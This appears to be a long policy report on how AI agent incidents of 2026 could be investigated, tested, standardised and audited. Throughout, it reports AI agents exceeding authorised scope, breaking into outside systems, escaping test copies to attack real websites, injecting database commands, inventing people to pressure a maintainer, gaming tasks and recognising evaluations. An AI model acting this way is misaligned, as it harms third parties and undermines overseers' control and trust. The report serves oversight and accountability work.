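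The two reports also differ on what motivated the agents. OpenAI names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the scorer. OpenAI discusses the scorer too, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, but it affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible might have, and OpenAI says it is now training them to do so. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

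OpenAI's most useful finding for other developers may be that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. No outsider has examined that evidence. When Representative Casar asked for the logs, OpenAI referred him to published material, and he told the company its response was "insufficient".

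Anthropic published an assessment of its agents' break-ins in September. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR has eight weeks, and it can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are considerably better than those at OpenAI because METR can look for a wider pattern. But both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could refuse one if the inquiry became uncomfortable.

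### The case for a federal investigator

On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the letter. MeriTalk reported that they wanted the government to work with independent auditors to find out how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting rules were adequate. The terms that OpenAI and METR had agreed the day before did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

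The advocacy group Public Citizen, which also signed the letter, wanted Congress to investigate. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argued that voluntary arrangements leave companies to decide what outsiders learn. Congressional committees can compel testimony, which makes them a plausible substitute in an emergency. However, they have few technical staff, and their members have to consider re-election.

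A commentary in Fortune (2026) claimed that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible, and it had no right to see OpenAI's records.

In September, Arnold and Llerena proposed a permanent federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In passages from their *Guardian* article quoted by Common Dreams, they noted that everyone known to have examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. The proposed body could demand documents and testimony, inspect the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only after a defined trigger, keep to the incident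 in question and safeguard certain confidential information. It would also take priority over other agencies, so that a company would not face several inquiries at once.

#### How the transport board works

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and records. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, because an investigator may need to criticise the department's rules and inspectors.

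The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their probable cause and prevent others, and leaves blame to the courts. Federal law bars the use of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can still obtain much of the factual evidence. If the attorney general concludes that a crash may have been a crime, the FBI takes over the investigation. A body that investigates AI incidents would need a similar rule, since a break-in by an AI agent could turn out to be an accident or something a person told it to do.

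The board relies heavily on the companies involved. Under its "party system", the airline, the manufacturer and others with relevant expertise supply engineers to help establish the facts. They may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. The board then publishes its findings, usually with a large file of evidence.

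In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the National Transportation Safety Board had found more than 15,000 occasions since 2021 when helicopters and airliners came close to each other near the same airport, and had urged the FAA to restrict the helicopter route, which the FAA agreed to do. Much as with the AI companies' logs, evidence of the danger was already in existing records, but nobody had acted on it.

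The board's recommendations have no legal force. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days, but it may refuse to adopt them. In July 2026, a year and a half after the collision, the board's chair issued a statement about recommendations that were still open, according to the NTSB.

### A warning from cybersecurity

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work within the Department of Homeland Security the following year. Its members came from government and technology companies, and they had to stand aside from reviews in which they had a conflict of interest. The board could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

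The board still produced one tough report. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. But the board never fully reviewed the SolarWinds hack, a breach of several federal agencies, even though the president's order had named it as the board's first subject. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies.

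An AI investigator created by executive order could end the same way. A statute, fixed terms for members and a separate budget would make it harder, but not impossible, to shut down an inconvenient inquiry. In May 2025 the president removed the NTSB's vice chair, whose term had not ended.

| Investigator | Can it compel evidence? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
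| NTSB | yes | the board, within its statute | the board |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | no | the board and the government | Department of Homeland Security |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | no | OpenAI, by agreement | the investigators, subject to OpenAI's deletions |
| OpenAI or Anthropic on itself | has its own records | the company | the company |

### Would it work for AI?

Few people outside the AI companies could do what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did, and an investigating body would have as much trouble as a reporting office in paying enough to hire them. The transport board also has trouble covering its work. According to Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, it has in recent years left the work at the scene of roughly one in five fatal crashes to the FAA or others. That is awkward when the FAA's own conduct may have contributed to the crash.

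However, an AI investigation agency could be small, because few incidents would need a full inquiry. NTSB (2025) requested $145 million for 445 full-time posts, or about $326,000 per post. Fifty investigators at twice that rate would cost about $33 million a year. Computing would cost extra, since METR used $400,000 of it in six days. The agency could borrow specialists, as the NTSB does, but many AI specialists have worked for a developer or depend on one for access to its models. Even METR, which refused payment, needs companies to keep inviting it in. A legal right of entry would remove most of that dependence.

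Trade secrets look manageable. Aircraft manufacturers have them too, and the NTSB can keep commercial information confidential unless safety requires disclosure. The important difference from METR's terms at OpenAI is that the investigator decides what to disclose. How OpenAI trained its internal model is a legitimate secret, but it may also be the cause of the incident, so the company shouldn't be the only one to weigh secrecy against disclosure.

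The national security objection is more serious. Details of a break-in can help the next attacker, so an agency that collected full accounts would be a tempting target for spies. Investigators could withhold technical details until the affected companies had repaired the flaws, or put them in a classified annex. The organisational lessons are much safer to publish, because knowing that on-call staff let a test continue wouldn't help an attacker. A government might still classify an entire inquiry, particularly if the agent was working for the military, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did so to protect secrets or to avoid blame. The collision near Washington at least shows that civilians can investigate an accident involving the armed forces.

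AI systems also change faster than aircraft. Carnegie Mellon University's presentation to NIST's workshop lists data updates, retraining and incident response among the points where more can go wrong. A developer could replace a model, its instructions and its tools before an inquiry had properly begun. A duty to preserve evidence would help if it covered the exact version of the model as well as the logs. OpenAI sensibly quarantined the main model after the Hugging Face breach, but a quarantined model is of limited use as evidence unless investigators can run it.

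#### Can anyone replay what happened?

A language model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, and an investigator can't easily recreate a situation in which over a thousand agents influenced one another for days. The models' written reasoning helps, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect what produced an action.

In simpler cases, though, AI investigators can rerun an incident many times with one thing changed, which aviation investigators can't do with a crash. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a particular tool, but disobeyed when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared when the researcher added instructions for what to do if the tool failed, which suggests that the model had merely been unsure what to do. In another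 experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often cheated by building the sample problems it had been given into its solution, but stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

OpenAI ran a comparable test after the breach and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This provided evidence about one contributing factor without anyone having to reproduce the original events. An outside investigator with the same access could repeat the experiment and try conditions that the company had not thought of or had preferred not to try. The result would be only a probability, but the NTSB also reports only "probable" causes.

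### Passing on the lessons and checking the repairs

When investigators find a flaw in a piece of software, they can tell its maker, who sends a fix to everyone who uses it. OpenAI did this after its agents exploited flaws in a supplier's product. No similar route exists for sharing the discovery that a training method encourages agents to cheat, or that nobody on call had clear authority to stop a test. The information-sharing agreement between the largest developers doesn't clearly cover agents that misbehave on their own, so other companies have to read OpenAI's report and decide whether it applies to them. Although no rule required it, Anthropic searched its records within two days of OpenAI's first disclosure.

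According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour routinely and to trace the most serious ones back to the training and deployment conditions that produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review those investigations. They could recommend changes to the whole industry, whereas a company reporting on itself naturally concentrates on its own repairs.

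Somebody also has to check whether the recommended fixes are made. The NTSB keeps a public record of each recommendation, with the recipient's reply and the board's view of whether the response is acceptable. It can't order an airline to follow a recommendation, but the FAA can, and a long-ignored recommendation embarrasses both the airline and the FAA. No federal regulator in the United States clearly has the FAA's role for AI, so an AI incident board might have little besides publicity to get its recommendations followed.

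OpenAI says it now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. When one of the most severe alerts sounds, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed these plans. METR's terms excluded the plans. Most of the promises are specific enough for an outsider to test. An inspector could stage a severe alert at night and time the response, then pick a month's test runs at random and count how many had a working monitor.

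## How are safety tests and standards written for risks nobody has measured?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is easy to check because the company wrote it down. Nobody has agreed on a comparable rule for what an AI agent should do when its task turns out to be impossible, or for how often it may overstep before its developer should withhold it. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and choose their own pass marks. Standards bodies are working on shared rules, but this usually takes years, and they can't specify a measurement until someone knows how to make it.

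### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 independent tasks and sees no dangerous failure. If the chance of such a failure on each task is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails dangerously on no more than about 0.3% of such tasks. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the upper bound after n clean trials is roughly 3/n.

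The true failure rate may be much lower than 0.3%, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.3%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 600,000 a day.

The tester would need 3 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million uses. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. A popular chatbot collects trials much faster once it is on sale. This is a good reason to release a model in stages and watch it closely, but customers then become part of the test.

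The calculation also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

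Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no such cases in 44 runs combined, but that is too few runs to show that they are safe. If they had all misbehaved at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one run in 35, there would still have been a 28% chance of seeing no cases. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

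### Failures that nobody thought to include

A larger problem is that the rule of three applies only to the kinds of situations the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of real uses differ from anything in the benchmark, and the model fails in 5% of those. At 100 million uses a day, there would be 50,000 failures a day that rerunning the benchmark would not reveal.

In 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. This is a sensible addition, but it came after the failure. The company also built a test called Siren, which puts agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure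 AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), which quotes a report in Wired. Siren probably tests a wider range of behaviour than a fixed list of questions would, although researchers still have to think of the temptations.

A benchmark may also fail to measure what its name suggests. A test of "harmlessness" might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. An agent that always refuses to explain how to hack a company could score well on this test and still hack one to finish a task. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were meant to measure vague or disputed concepts, and only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended that developers report probabilities and map what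 their tests can't measure.

Benchmarks get less useful as models improve. When every leading model scores close to 100%, the scores no longer separate a safe model from a slightly less safe one. Models also learn to recognise tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

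In several of the 2026 break-ins, models made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real, and AISI can't yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real may look more dangerous in a test than it would be in use. Both good and bad test results are therefore hard to interpret.

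Judgements about risk can also become outdated. When AISI tested earlier, weaker models, it judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Someone therefore has to keep checking the tests as well as the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, has begun auditing benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

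### A pass mark that outsiders can't see

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had reportedly planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, from October. According to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its actions.

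These seem like the right things to test. Agents had exceeded their authorised scope in most of that year's break-ins, and an agent that misreports its actions could hide the next one. The decision was presumably also expensive, since OpenAI gave up a finished product in a competitive market, and it could have found a cheaper option if it had only wanted to look careful.

But outsiders can confirm little except that OpenAI did not release the model. To check the reasoning, they would need to see the tasks, the number of trials, the pass mark and the date OpenAI set that mark. The number of trials matters because a difference in a small test may be due to chance. Suppose the old model had failed 20 tasks out of 1,000 and the new one 30. If the two were equally reliable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 200 and 300 failures out of 10,000, the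 difference would almost certainly be real.

"Worse than its predecessor" is also a relative standard, and the predecessor may not have been safe enough. The results for models that passed would be more informative. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and an outsider judging how strict the standard is would want to know by how much that model passed and whether the standard had changed in the meantime. Breaking a threshold in its published safety framework could have legal consequences for OpenAI under California's SB 53, but OpenAI chooses the threshold.

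Staff can still use a model that their company has decided not to sell. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not released, so a release threshold could not have prevented that incident.

### How a formal standard is made

A shared standard would at least let outsiders compare companies by the same measure. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes what this requires. A law states an aim, such as fairness, a standard turns the aim into requirements, and an assessment procedure sets out how to check them. Researchers supply the tools and metrics, and an auditor certifies the result. Agarwal and Nene point out that laws such as the EU AI Act may demand a fairness assessment without specifying the methods or benchmarks. The gap is wider for AI agents that exceed their instructions. Companies have some private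 tests for this behaviour, but there is no agreed procedure or metric, so a certificate would rest on little evidence.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, rather than companies or governments. Members vote on whether to start a project, and experts they nominate write the drafts. The experts work by consensus, which for ISO means that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point, even if some still disagree.

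The national bodies vote on a complete draft over 12 weeks, with one vote per country. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, not counting abstentions, vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it needs technical changes, an eight-week final vote follows. ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years. By the time ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023, chatbots had become a mass product and companies were starting to build agents on them.

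#### The late European standards

European standards for AI have more legal force, because following them will help a company show that it complies with the AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures meant to make the main standards available by the end of 2026, about 20 months late. One measure lets a draft be published after a successful first vote, without the usual second one. The Commission must then cite a standard in the EU's Official Journal before regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the law.

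In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, largely because the standards were not ready. Lawmakers agreed to a postponement that gives companies 16 more months in sensitive areas such as hiring, and 12 more for regulated products. A fair argument for this is that companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing which methods regulators would accept. But it also means that a company that dislikes the rules and has experts on the committee could gain from slow work. The delay doesn't prove that any company deliberately slowed the work, because turning a word like "robustness" into a test method takes a long time even when everyone is trying.

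These standards would not have helped much with the agent break-ins of 2026 even if they had been on time, because they are not written for the general-purpose models behind the agents.

### Certifying the organisation instead of the model

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. It sets no maximum failure rate and no test that a model has to pass. Critics say such standards certify paperwork, since a company can have excellent procedures for assessing a risk and still misjudge it.

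Anthropic's experience gives the critics some support. The company announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, and in 2026 its models broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests. The certificate had never covered how a model would behave in such a test, so the break-ins did not make it false, but a customer who took it as evidence about the models' conduct would have been mistaken.

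The best evidence that procedures can reduce harm, even when a standard sets no limit on it, comes from workplace safety, where researchers can count injuries. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification, but certification was also followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses.

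It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A factory manager who sets up a system for finding hazards already knows that wet floors and unguarded machines cause injuries, and can check the injury log to see whether the system works. An AI developer may have the same kind of system but no list of known hazards to start from. Management standards probably help most with known problems that people neglect, such as ignored alerts, and least with behaviour nobody has seen before.

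### Faster routes

Other bodies can produce rules more quickly than ISO, usually by consulting fewer people or settling less. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They saved time partly by leaving the hardest question to the companies. The Code requires each signatory to define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable.

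In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance, which does not need a vote of national bodies but can still be slow to produce. NIST's *Incident Response* page shows that the agency issued a draft of its current guidance on cybersecurity incidents on 3 April 2024 and the final version exactly a year later, even though it was revising an existing document on a subject that specialists understood well.

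NIST is at an earlier stage with AI incidents. It held its workshop on 14 May 2026 and published the resulting report, IR 8621, in early November. Much of the report lists work still to be done. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance, look into new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, divides the work between attacks on AI systems and harm from AI misuse or malfunction. Break-ins by AI agents fall into both groups, so the two sets of guidance will need to be compatible.

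The vocabulary changed during those months too. NIST invited people to a workshop on "AI" incident management, but its report on the workshop uses "SI", for super intelligence. In the meantime, agents had broken out of tests at several companies, and NIST and two other agencies had already issued their October practices on control incidents. Agencies can evidently write guidance quickly when events force them to, though it is too early to tell how good that guidance is.

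#### Rules from the people affected

Some of the fastest proposals have come from organisations involved in an incident. In October 2026, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to attack Epoch AI's website. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff but obtained no private data.

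*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Trajectory gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for benchmark answers that did not exist, searched for hidden parts of a website and tried to inject commands into its database. Twice, when Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back to it. Trajectory's own report also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

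Epoch proposed three minimum rules for firms that test AI systems. As Neely summarises them, evaluators should obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively while it runs, and report fully afterwards. AISI's experience gives the monitoring rule good support. It discovered its own incident only because general security software flagged unusual traffic, and it independently concluded that it needed monitoring designed to watch each evaluation live.

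Consent is harder to apply. An evaluator can ask permission from the owner of a system that it expects an agent to use, but an agent with open internet access may target a system that nobody expected, as AISI's did with a public software project. "Full" reporting also needs a definition. Reporting every odd thing an agent tries would take much of evaluators' time, but reporting less requires someone to decide what to leave out.

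Nobody can currently enforce these rules. Neely thinks publicity can provide much of the pressure to follow them, because Epoch and Trajectory each knew that the other would publish. He compares their reports to the ship inspections of Lloyd's Register and the electrical testing of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded from 1894, long before the government wrote such tests into law. The comparison depends on somebody outside the company noticing the harm. Epoch noticed and had an audience, but in most of the 2026 break-ins, the victims did not know about them until a developer told them. Private practice has also not always come before government rules. After a boiler explosion in a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state issued boiler rules, and American engineers published their national boiler code several years later.

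#### What evaluators can already specify

Evaluators may do better to write rules for the test environment than for the model, because an engineer can check whether a network connection is open, but nobody knows how to certify that an agent will never try to leave a test. AISI likewise says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations in the meantime. Irregular, the firm behind several of the faulty tests, told The Record that it was writing a paper on best practice for containment. In one of its tests, a misconfiguration let an OpenAI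 model reach the public internet, where it compromised a real website with the same name as the fictional target. A rule against giving targets the names of real websites would be quick to write and check, but probably nobody would have thought to write one before this kind of mistake happened.

| Route | Who decides | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | national standards bodies, one vote each | about three years | voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
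| European standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC's national members | May 2023 to a target of late 2026 | regulators presume compliance once the Commission cites them |
| EU Code of Practice | independent experts, then the Commission | about nine months | helps signatories show compliance |
| NIST guidance on cyber incidents | NIST, after public comment | one year from draft to final | voluntary |
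| AISI's new test controls | AISI | about nine weeks | binds only AISI |
| Epoch AI's minimum rules | Epoch AI | six weeks at most | none beyond publicity |

Containment rules protect the public during tests but not once customers have the product, because a product such as an AI travel agent needs internet access to be useful.

### Who writes the rules, and how long do weak ones last?

Working on a standard takes many hours over several years, and participants usually need an employer who will pay for their time. Large companies can afford this more easily than charities or universities. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2025) reported in *Bias Baked In* that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies. A company can influence the result without behaving badly, because its engineers will naturally suggest the methods they already use, which are also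 the cheapest for the company to adopt.

Defenders of the process can argue that companies know the most about how their systems fail, and that national bodies, not companies, vote on the standards. The EU also helps fund groups that represent consumers and workers. These safeguards are reasonable, but a national body can only choose among texts its experts understand, and few people outside industry have run a large model.

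Governments have not built much expertise of their own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed work that governments keep secret and given credit for arrangements that exist only on paper. A government that has an AI office but can't test a model will have to rely on the developer's experts when it helps write a test.

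An early standard may also preserve weak practices. If a committee had written a standard for testing agents in early 2026, it might well have allowed open internet access during hacking tests, which AISI says was common then. ISO can go up to five years between reviews of a standard, so a mistake could last through many generations of models. Europe's decision to skip a second vote adds to this risk by removing a chance to catch errors.

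Waiting to set a standard lets every company keep its private pass mark. A reasonable compromise would be to set lasting requirements and revise the details often. For example, a standard could require developers to test each agent on tasks that it can't complete legitimately, while a smaller group replaced the tasks every few months. It could also require every developer to publish the number of trials, the number of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate and the conditions that the test did not cover. A company with 1,000 clean trials would then have to report an upper bound of 0.3% instead of zero. Neither requirement depends on agreement about how safe an agent must be.

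## What can an audit establish before there is an agreed standard?

If a developer reports 1,000 clean trials, an outside auditor still has to check that the trials took place, that they were clean, and that the company ran them on the model it released. An audit can begin before a standards committee has agreed on anything. It needs only a written statement from a company or legislature that an outsider can compare with the facts, though it can only be as demanding as that statement.

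In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring audits of large AI developers, members of Congress proposed a federal scheme, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. These plans are worded similarly but call for quite different examinations.

### One promise, three audits

Suppose a developer promises in its policy to test each new model on hacking tasks before release, and to add safeguards before releasing any model that completes more than 20% of them. An auditor could ask whether the developer kept its promise (a policy audit), whether it obeyed the law (a legal audit), or whether the model is safe enough to release (a safety audit).

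| Audit | What the auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|
| Policy audit | the policy in force on the release date; a list of all releases, taken from the company's deployment system; dated logs showing which version took the test; the score; the name of whoever approved the release |
| Legal audit | everything the law made the company publish or file; the reasons for any redactions; internal results, to compare with the company's public statements |
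| Safety audit | the test tasks; evidence that success on them predicts real hacking; how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities; attempts to defeat the safeguards; the reason for choosing 20% |

A policy audit mostly involves checking dates and versions. An auditor might find from the logs that the company tested the model on 3 March, trained it further, and released the result on 20 March without testing it again. Whether this broke the promise depends on what the policy means by "a new model".

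In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. An auditor could have established which safeguards were in place, but could not have settled what the ambiguous wording required.

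Competent outsiders could carry out policy and legal audits today. A safety audit needs tests that predict harm and an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and for most of the dangers in question neither exists yet. An auditor can still reach some negative conclusions without them. For example, she can show that a safeguard is inadequate by defeating it in an afternoon, though failing to defeat it would be much weaker evidence that it is adequate.

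A company can easily pass a policy audit by promising little. A developer that expects an audit may weaken "we will test every model" to "we will test models where appropriate".

### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the Act takes effect. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

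The Act, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, its cybersecurity and its internal use of models. An auditor checks every year whether the company has complied with the section of the Act that contains these requirements. Because breaking the framework also breaks the law, this legal audit includes a policy audit. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

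The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earned large consulting fees from a developer could also audit it. The Act also doesn't expressly exclude a firm that helped write the framework.

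The auditor is also supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards of that name, which help an auditor sample records and document evidence, but not judge whether a test of a frontier model was carried out properly.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they might struggle to judge whether the developer removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. But the developer must describe and justify each redaction.

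An auditor who finds a serious breach cannot stop a release. The attorney general can use the finding to seek the Act's usual penalties, but these are small for a company of this size, and publicity may matter more to the company.

The audit also leaves out the duty to report critical safety incidents, because it covers the section on frameworks and transparency and that duty is in the next one. An auditor would check whether the company has a procedure for identifying such incidents, but the Act does not require the auditor to check that the company reported them all. This looks like an oversight, because the Act accepts a federal scheme as a substitute only if that scheme includes audits of incident reporting.

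### California and New York

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement in California's or New York's law. Both laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a company could apparently comply by reporting that it hardly used any. Advocates pushed for mandatory audits in both states, but the final laws left them out, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

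California has since begun to address the lack of an agreed standard through legislation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), an article from an advocacy group, lists two California measures among the year's new laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing.

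California is preparing to regulate auditors, although its frontier law doesn't require anyone to hire them. Illinois does require companies to hire auditors, but nobody licenses those auditors. The two approaches could fit together reasonably well if a firm on California's register did the Illinois audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

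### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The most ambitious plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and President Trump opposes federal AI legislation.

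The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual policy audit of any developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The audit would check the developer against its own framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to pass by promising little.

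The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months. This safety audit needs a standard for what is safe enough, and under the bill a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

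Suppose people expect a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and fear a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. On a simple reading, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A verifier would have to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, and no existing test can do that for an event that has never happened. The formula also allows more danger as a model becomes more useful. If the expected benefits doubled, the acceptable chance would rise to 2%, even if the people who gained were not the people at risk.

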